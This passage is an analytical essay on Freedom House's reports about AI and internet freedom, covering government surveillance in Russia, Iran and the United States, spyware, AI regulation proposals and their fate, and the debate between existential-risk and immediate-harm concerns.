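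The count of 40 measures how many countries have a surveillance programme, and Freedom House overstated what it shows. *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019), a summary of the edition, says that 89 percent of internet users, "or nearly 3 billion people", "are being monitored". That percentage is the share of users in the 65 assessed countries who live in one of the 40 with a programme. A country's entire online population would be included even if its programme followed only a few thousand accounts.

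The link between monitoring and arrests is also looser than the examples suggest. In October 2018, Vietnam announced a national unit equipped to analyse and categorise millions of posts. Shahbaz and Funk mention it alongside the activist Lê Đình Lượng, but he received his 20-year sentence, partly for Facebook posts, weeks before the announcement. People also still did much of the monitoring themselves. Iran boasted of 42,000 volunteers who monitored online speech, and a researcher who found an unsecured database of 364 million Chinese users' profiles, messages and files concluded that police used it to track people manually.

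### Monitoring protesters in democracies

Some of the clearest cases in the 2019 chapter come from countries with strong legal protections. London police reportedly used location tracking and sentiment analysis of social media posts to compile secret dossiers on nearly 9,000 activists, many of whom had no criminal background. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection drew up a list of 59 activists, journalists, lawyers and Facebook group administrators for closer scrutiny. Nine of those cases led to arrests. Immigration and Customs Enforcement monitored social media in New York to learn about groups protesting the government's immigration and gun policies.

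CBP's searches of phones and computers also rose, from 8,503 in the 2015 fiscal year to 33,295 in 2018, while travel into the country grew by less than 3 percent. Searching a phone requires no AI, but the contents often ended up in large databases shared between agencies. One such system, FALCON, lets agents combine data from border searches with data bought from private brokers and look for links between people. ICE gave the data analytics firm Palantir a one-year contract worth $42.3 million for the system.

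Freedom House recommended in 2019 that authorities not proactively monitor social media for peaceful protests. Seven years later, Vesteinsson reported that federal law enforcement had extensively surveilled online activists mobilising against the presence of ICE agents in Minnesota. The government also prosecuted online journalists who had covered the protests. The United States' score stayed at 73 because the restrictions that had cost it three points the year before persisted. Vesteinsson does not say what tools law enforcement used, so the Minnesota case is evidence of political surveillance but not specifically of AI.

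### From a camera to an arrest in Russia

It is easier to trace how facial recognition leads to punishment. The software finds a face in a video frame, converts it into a set of numbers and compares them with those of known faces. If the similarity passes a chosen threshold, the system alerts the police. Lowering the threshold helps the police find more of the people they are looking for, but also leads them to stop more people by mistake.

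Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial recognition surveillance system* describes a central store of video from a large share of Moscow's cameras, which police search for suspects with a program called PARSIV. NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian provided algorithms when the city deployed AI widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. All three companies are Russian, so Moscow did not need to import its recognition software from China.

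The Star's *The cyber gulag* (2023), an Associated Press story, reports that police detained Yekaterina Maksimova, a journalist and activist, five times in a year after cameras in the Moscow metro "reacted" to her. The officers often seemed not to know why and let her go after a few hours. The technology had apparently identified her correctly each time. The problem was that somebody had put an activist on a watch list, which better software would not fix. Her account depends on what the police told her, but five detentions in one transport system are unlikely to be a coincidence.

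In March 2024 Russian authorities detained at least 15 people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after identifying them with facial recognition. Other evidence consists of official claims. The interior ministry said in 2021 that it had more than 5,000 cameras with facial recognition outside Moscow, but this figure does not show how many people they identified. In 2022 a state agency spent 57 million roubles on Oculus, an AI system for finding banned text and images online. An official said that Oculus could examine far more material than staff could, which does not show how accurate it is.

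### Enforcing the hijab in Iran

Iran uses several technologies to enforce its compulsory headscarf law. The best documented is Nazer, a police app that relies on human informers. A UN fact-finding mission reported on it in March 2025, and Pishtaz News (2025) describes how it works. Police officers and vetted members of the public can report a woman without a headscarf in a vehicle by entering its number plate, the place and the time. The system flags the vehicle, notifies the police and texts the registered owner. After repeated violations, the police impound the vehicle. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

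That process doesn't require facial recognition. The app identifies a vehicle, so the punishment falls on its owner, who may not be the woman who was reported. This evidence is unusually solid because the investigators obtained the app itself.

The mission also found that the authorities installed facial recognition at the entrance gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran, partly to find women without headscarves, according to Dawn's *Iran using tech to enforce women's dress code, claims UN report*. This could involve both detecting uncovered hair, which software can do without identifying the woman, and identifying her, which requires a photograph to match. A university is likely to have photographs of its own students, but a motorway camera is unlikely to be linked to photographs of everyone who passes. *The State of the World's Human Rights; Iran 2024* also records the use of facial recognition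 in a crackdown that began in April 2024, known as the Noor Plan. These accounts establish that Iran uses the technology, but not that it can identify any woman in any crowd.

Freedom House's *Iran*, the 2025 country report, reports that authorities in Isfahan used IMSI catchers to identify women and track their locations. These devices intercept mobile traffic and collect the identity numbers of nearby phones. Because Iranians must show identification to buy a SIM card, the authorities can link a number to a name.

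Freedom House shortened some of its country reports in 2025, including those on Iran and Russia. The Iran report covers surveillance in a single item, and the Russia report does not describe facial recognition. The scores do not make up for the missing detail, since Iran already had 0 out of 6 points for state surveillance in 2024 and Russia remained at 1. The 2026 country reports are also short, but Vesteinsson describes surveillance through the internet connection in that year's main essay. Iranians who wanted access to the global internet could buy "Internet Pro" at five times the normal price if they consented to surveillance. In Russia, the research group RKS Global found that many mainstream services were checking whether their users had a virtual private network.

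### Spyware and critics abroad

Governments that cannot watch exiles with cameras can still try to hack their phones, and commercial spyware does this remotely and in secret. In 2023 researchers confirmed that Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, had infected the iPhone of Galina Timchenko, who runs the Russian news outlet Meduza from Latvia, but they could not establish who was responsible. Cheaper methods also work. In late 2022 hackers aligned with Iran's government sent deceptive WhatsApp links to two Human Rights Watch employees and at least 18 other activists, journalists, researchers and politicians. Neither the Pegasus infection nor the WhatsApp attack depended on AI.

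Freedom House studies such campaigns in a separate project on transnational repression, meaning a government's attacks on its critics in other countries. The project's database counts direct physical incidents, such as assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations. Freedom House considers spyware and online threats part of the same pattern but doesn't count them. Leaving them out makes the database more reliable, since a deportation is usually documented and the culprit known, but it also means the database can't show whether digital attacks are increasing.

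Freedom House's policy advice on surveillance exports goes back to the 2018 edition, where Shahbaz proposed tighter trade controls and sanctions on technology companies that enable abuses. In 2019, Freedom House more specifically asked the United States to put tools for monitoring and intercepting communications on its Commerce Control List, which sets licensing rules for exports, and to restrict sales to countries that any Freedom House publication ranked Partly Free or Not Free. Exporters would also have to report each year on the human rights effects of their sales. A one-point change in a country's Freedom House score could then close a market, which is a heavy consequence for a score that depends partly on judgement. US export law also has limited reach over Israeli or Chinese sellers.

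Ending a contract does not necessarily disable surveillance equipment that the customer already owns, as the case of the Israeli company Cellebrite shows. Cellebrite makes tools that extract data from phones, usually once the authorities have physical possession of the device. CBP bought its technology, and Serbian authorities used it on the phones of journalists and activists during the protests that began in November 2024. Cellebrite said it had stopped selling to Russia, but in June 2026 Access Now's *Russian Federation, Russia* reported that Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, had confirmed evidence that Russian authorities later used a Cellebrite tool against the opposition activist Andrei Pivovarov.

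The United States took its main steps against spyware in 2023, and Freedom House praised them. In March, President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments could use to violate human rights or target Americans. Months later, officials put the spyware firms Intellexa and Cytrox on the Entity List, which restricts their dealings with American companies. Eleven democracies, including the United States and Costa Rica, agreed to limit their own use of spyware and to persuade allies to adopt similar safeguards. Vesteinsson's 2026 essay does not discuss commercial spyware or assess whether those governments kept the agreement. Even full compliance would not stop other governments from buying spyware, including from firms on the Entity List.

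## What Freedom House asks of governments and companies

Freedom House wants governments to regulate AI by law, but its reports describe many governments that regulate technology to control speech. Its recommendations are therefore meant to restrain regulators as much as companies.

### Why voluntary promises were not enough

The 2023 argument for binding rules rests on the experience of social media, where democracies relied heavily on platforms to regulate themselves and several platforms then cut the staff who did that work. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed experts on trust and safety, human rights, and the politics of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and Amazon's Twitch also shrank teams working on subjects such as elections, AI ethics and content moderation. Freedom House concluded that companies seemed to be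 counting on AI to replace the lost expertise, even for problems that AI had caused.

In July 2023 seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety and security. Freedom House called self-regulation an important starting point but also wanted government oversight.

The layoffs show that a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when money is short or the owner changes, but not that a legal duty would have produced better moderation. India and Vietnam had imposed legal duties on platforms, and Freedom House objected that those duties amounted to censorship.

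The organisation had worried about bad regulation for years. Shahbaz, Funk and Hackl (2020), in *User Privacy or Cyber Sovereignty?*, examined data localisation in eight countries, where rules require companies to store people's data inside the country. Local storage puts the data within easier reach of the local police, though governments often defend it as a way to protect privacy. The paper argues that security agencies borrow the language of privacy to expand surveillance. The EU's data protection law shows that privacy doesn't require localisation, since it lets personal data go to countries with adequate safeguards. In its *FOC Joint Statement on Restrictive Data Localisation Laws*, the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinate diplomacy on human rights online, likewise accuses authoritarian governments of using privacy and security as a pretext.

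Shahbaz and colleagues propose judging a localisation law by what it covers and requires, by how the government made it and whether an independent court can review it, and by whether the state generally respects rights and the rule of law. The same wording can therefore be acceptable in one country and dangerous in another.

Freedom House applied this suspicion more widely in the next editions of Freedom on the Net. The 2020 edition included a chapter on the appeal of "cyber sovereignty", a state's claim to control the internet within its borders. The 2021 edition, *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech*, found that at least 48 of 70 governments had pursued new rules for technology companies, and warned that many were using the rules to suppress speech or gain access to private data. By the following year, Freedom House had largely settled on a remedy. Its *Policy Recommendations* (2022) asked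 that judges, rather than companies or executive agencies, decide whether content is illegal.

### The 2023 requests

Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2023) asks governments to require independent audits of AI products and assessments of their effects on human rights. When an automated system makes a decision about someone, such as deleting their post, Freedom House says that person should be told, get a clear explanation, and be able to have a human review the decision. It also wants regulators to have enough money and expertise to check that companies comply.

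Much of this came from earlier advice on social media. In 2022, Freedom House asked platforms to offer appeals, disclose how they train moderation software, and stop using that software to remove content without human review. Reusing the advice makes sense if AI mainly amplifies older forms of repression, but it fits some uses of AI badly. Someone whose post is deleted can complain, but nobody is notified when a chatbot leaves the Tiananmen massacre out of an answer, so finding such omissions would require an audit designed to detect them.

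To address AI fakes, Freedom House asks companies to label generated content with a cryptographic signature, which is data attached to a file that lets software check its origin. Freedom House's *The Democratic Stakes of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* concedes that these signatures do not work for text. It also warns that a badly designed signature could reveal who made a file, which would endanger a dissident.

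To limit surveillance, Freedom House wanted the EU to prohibit AI in facial recognition, real-time biometric identification and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crimes or offenders. The request appears in a passage about government surveillance, but read literally, it would also stop people unlocking their phones with their faces. Freedom House asked the US Congress for a privacy law that would let companies collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and stop them reusing it for another. It also wanted Congress to stop government agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

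Freedom House's main diplomatic request was for the Freedom Online Coalition, which the United States chaired in 2023, to speak out more, raise internet freedom in bodies such as the Group of Seven, and check whether its own members follow its principles. Digital Watch's *The State of Global Internet Freedom, Thirteen Years On* (2023), an account of the report's launch event, records that civil society groups also expected statements aimed at authoritarian governments and companies before the 2024 elections. They also wanted money for organisations that oppose digital repression. The check on members would probably be the hardest to win, because governments would have to agree to criticism of their own surveillance.

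### What became of them

The EU came closest to doing what Freedom House asked. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police may search recorded footage for a suspect if they get authorisation. The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but forecasting where crime will happen remains legal.

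The request for labelling was more successful. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must generally disclose them. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must carry out impact assessments, as must some private users, such as banks that score borrowers. The 2023 request was broader and covered any use of AI that puts human rights at risk.

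An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed some of these gains by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, including the impact assessments, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, says that European organisations worked together on the Act, but EU institutions then took steps to weaken its safeguards.

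Freedom House can take little credit for the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament had voted for a tougher ban on real-time biometric identification in June 2023, four months before the report came out, and the final text was weaker. Pressure from many groups moved policy partly in the direction Freedom House wanted.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the month the report appeared. The order directed the Department of Commerce to study watermarking and agencies to reduce algorithmic discrimination in public benefits. The administration had been drafting it before Freedom House published its request, so the timing is not evidence that the request influenced the order. Freedom House welcomed the order but warned that a later president could withdraw it, and urged Congress to put its protections into law. Congress did not, and President Trump revoked the order on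 20 January 2025.

Freedom House also wanted the Federal Election Commission to prohibit campaigns from intentionally misrepresenting candidates with AI-generated or manipulated images. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule, saying that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly concerns campaigns that pretend to speak or act for an opponent. It may not cover fabricated pictures of the opponent, such as the images of Trump embracing Fauci that circulated in 2023.

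The privacy requests were also unsuccessful. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Freedom House supported in 2022, expired without a vote in the full House or Senate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that Freedom House hoped would limit data collection by data brokers, but withdrew it in 2025.

The Freedom Online Coalition issued a joint statement on AI and human rights in 2025. It had issued one on the same subject in 2020, before Freedom House's AI report, so the later statement continued existing work. A statement is also much easier for a government to accept than the review of members' conduct that Freedom House wanted.

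### Two AI laws that Freedom House had reason to like

India's rules of February 2026 require platforms to prominently label AI-generated content, as Freedom House had long recommended. The same rules set the three-hour deadline for removing content that the authorities flag. That deadline applies whether or not AI made the content, so the government tightened a general censorship power through rules about AI.

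A shorter deadline makes a sudden burst of work much harder to handle, even if the total amount of reviewing stays the same. Suppose officials flag 100 posts at once and each takes half an hour to assess, for a total of 50 hours of work. With two reviewers on duty around the clock, a platform could meet the earlier 36-hour limit, but a three-hour limit would require 17 reviewers at once. A platform with too few reviewers will tend to delete posts before assessing them. Freedom House thinks judges should decide what is legal, but three hours isn't realistically enough time for a judge to rule.

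Vesteinsson calls labelling a positive step but reports fears that the government will use the deadline against journalism and satire. The two points are consistent, since India could have introduced the labels without changing the deadline. He names no post that a platform wrongly removed under the new limit, so his evidence so far is of a risk.

Labels can also do harm if officials decide what is fake. The law that authorities in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, used against two journalists also makes it a crime to imitate a person's image or voice with AI without permission. Its ban on disinformation required intent and exempted journalism, but authorities still detained the journalists after the governor called the video they had covered AI-generated. The charge would presumably be hard to prove, but the authorities could arrest people without proving it.

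Provenance marks would not have settled the dispute. A gang that films an accusation against a governor is unlikely to add one to the file, so nobody could tell from a missing mark whether the video was real.

The 2020 test for data laws helps distinguish the two cases. India's removal rule fails on scope because it gives officials too much power over too much content. The Mexican law fails mainly because of how the state behaves, and better drafting might not have helped. Requiring a judge to approve any arrest for online speech would have addressed the problem more directly than adding another exemption.

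A third comparison is the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request. The Nigerian code that Freedom House criticised in 2023 set the same deadline, but under the American law the request comes from the person depicted rather than a government agency, and the target is sexual abuse rather than political speech. Vesteinsson accordingly praises the criminal ban, but notes civil society's concern that the removal system lacks safeguards against false reports.

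### What changed after 2023

Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) says that many of its proposals "will look familiar" and that implementation has lagged behind rhetoric. Its advice on AI nevertheless became shorter and less specific.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Governments should require them for AI products | Governments should also carry them out on AI they build or use themselves |
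| Marks on AI content | Label content with a cryptographic signature and fund detection tools | Keep developing watermarks, which are no "silver-bullet", and protect vulnerable users' privacy |
| Facial recognition and predictive policing | The EU should prohibit them | No specific ban, but AI surveillance must be legal, necessary and proportionate |
| Human review of AI decisions | Governments should require it as an option | No request |
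| Privacy law | Congress should urgently pass one | Democracies in general should protect data |
| Freedom Online Coalition | Members should strengthen it | No request |

The new attention to governments' own AI follows from the 2025 essay's concern with AI sovereignty. Some omissions are easy to explain, since the EU had finished its AI Act and Biden's order was no longer in effect. The omission of human review is harder to explain, because automated moderation was still in use. A shorter document does not prove that Freedom House changed its mind, but a legislator who read only the 2025 version would find fewer proposals.

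Hendrix and Jahangir write that the 2026 recommendations largely repeat those of earlier years, but they identify support for satellite internet access as new. In 2025, Freedom House had asked satellite providers to resist improper government demands. Hendrix reports from the 2026 launch that Jennifer Brody, Freedom House's deputy director of policy and advocacy, called for expanding satellite service so that no government can impose a total blackout. Brody also wanted internet freedom to be central to decisions about AI from the start.

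Freedom House now extends that principle to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention. It wants societies to preserve free expression and open exchange as they adapt the internet to such systems. This goal is hard to disagree with, but whether anyone has met it is harder to check than with the 2023 requests, which were specific enough for outsiders to see which ones failed.

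### Reception and the argument over AI risk

Newspapers emphasized different parts of the 2023 edition. Taipei Times (2023) quoted Freedom House's president, Michael Abramowitz, on how AI can "supercharge" censorship, surveillance and disinformation. The Washington Post's editorial *What artificial intelligence means for internet freedom* (2023) called AI both good and bad news, and noted that older technologies accounted for much of the year's decline. Freedom House's own *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom’s Decline* (2023) offers some support for the good news, describing algorithms that learn to get around censorship by practising against real censors in China, Iran and Kazakhstan.

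Freedom House also took a side in a dispute among people who worry about AI, writing in the edition's essay that debates over existential risks from future AI "should not be allowed to overshadow" the harm AI is already doing to internet freedom. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

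People who put catastrophic risk first usually argue that extinction would be worse in scale than repression and also permanent, whereas a country can recover from repression, as Bangladesh began to do after its 2024 uprising. They conclude that even a small chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort, which would have to come before the disaster. Freedom House has stronger evidence for its concerns, since it can point to arrests and blocked websites, while estimates of extinction risk depend on judgements about systems that do not yet exist. But the lack of past cases is weak reassurance, because extinction could happen only once.

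In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms (*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, 2025). Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. For public opinion, this is evidence against Freedom House's fear. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may pass only one AI bill in a session.

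Others think the two concerns support each other. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that harms such as manipulation and surveillance could accumulate and weaken societies until a further shock becomes catastrophic. Independent audits and well-funded regulators would also help against both censorship and dangerous capabilities, although an auditor checking whether a model can help build a weapon might not notice that it avoids criticising a king. The harder disagreement is over how much power governments should have over AI. Preventing a catastrophe might require a government that can inspect and halt AI systems, but Freedom House would have good reason to fear that power in a repressive state.

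Defenders of free speech object to part of the programme even in democracies. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI content in elections, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The judge found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, which protects much false and mocking political speech. Freedom House's proposal for campaign advertising was narrower, covering only parties, committees and candidates who intentionally misrepresent someone. But campaigns also joke about their opponents, so the Federal Election Commission would have had to decide whether a fabricated image was a lie or satire.
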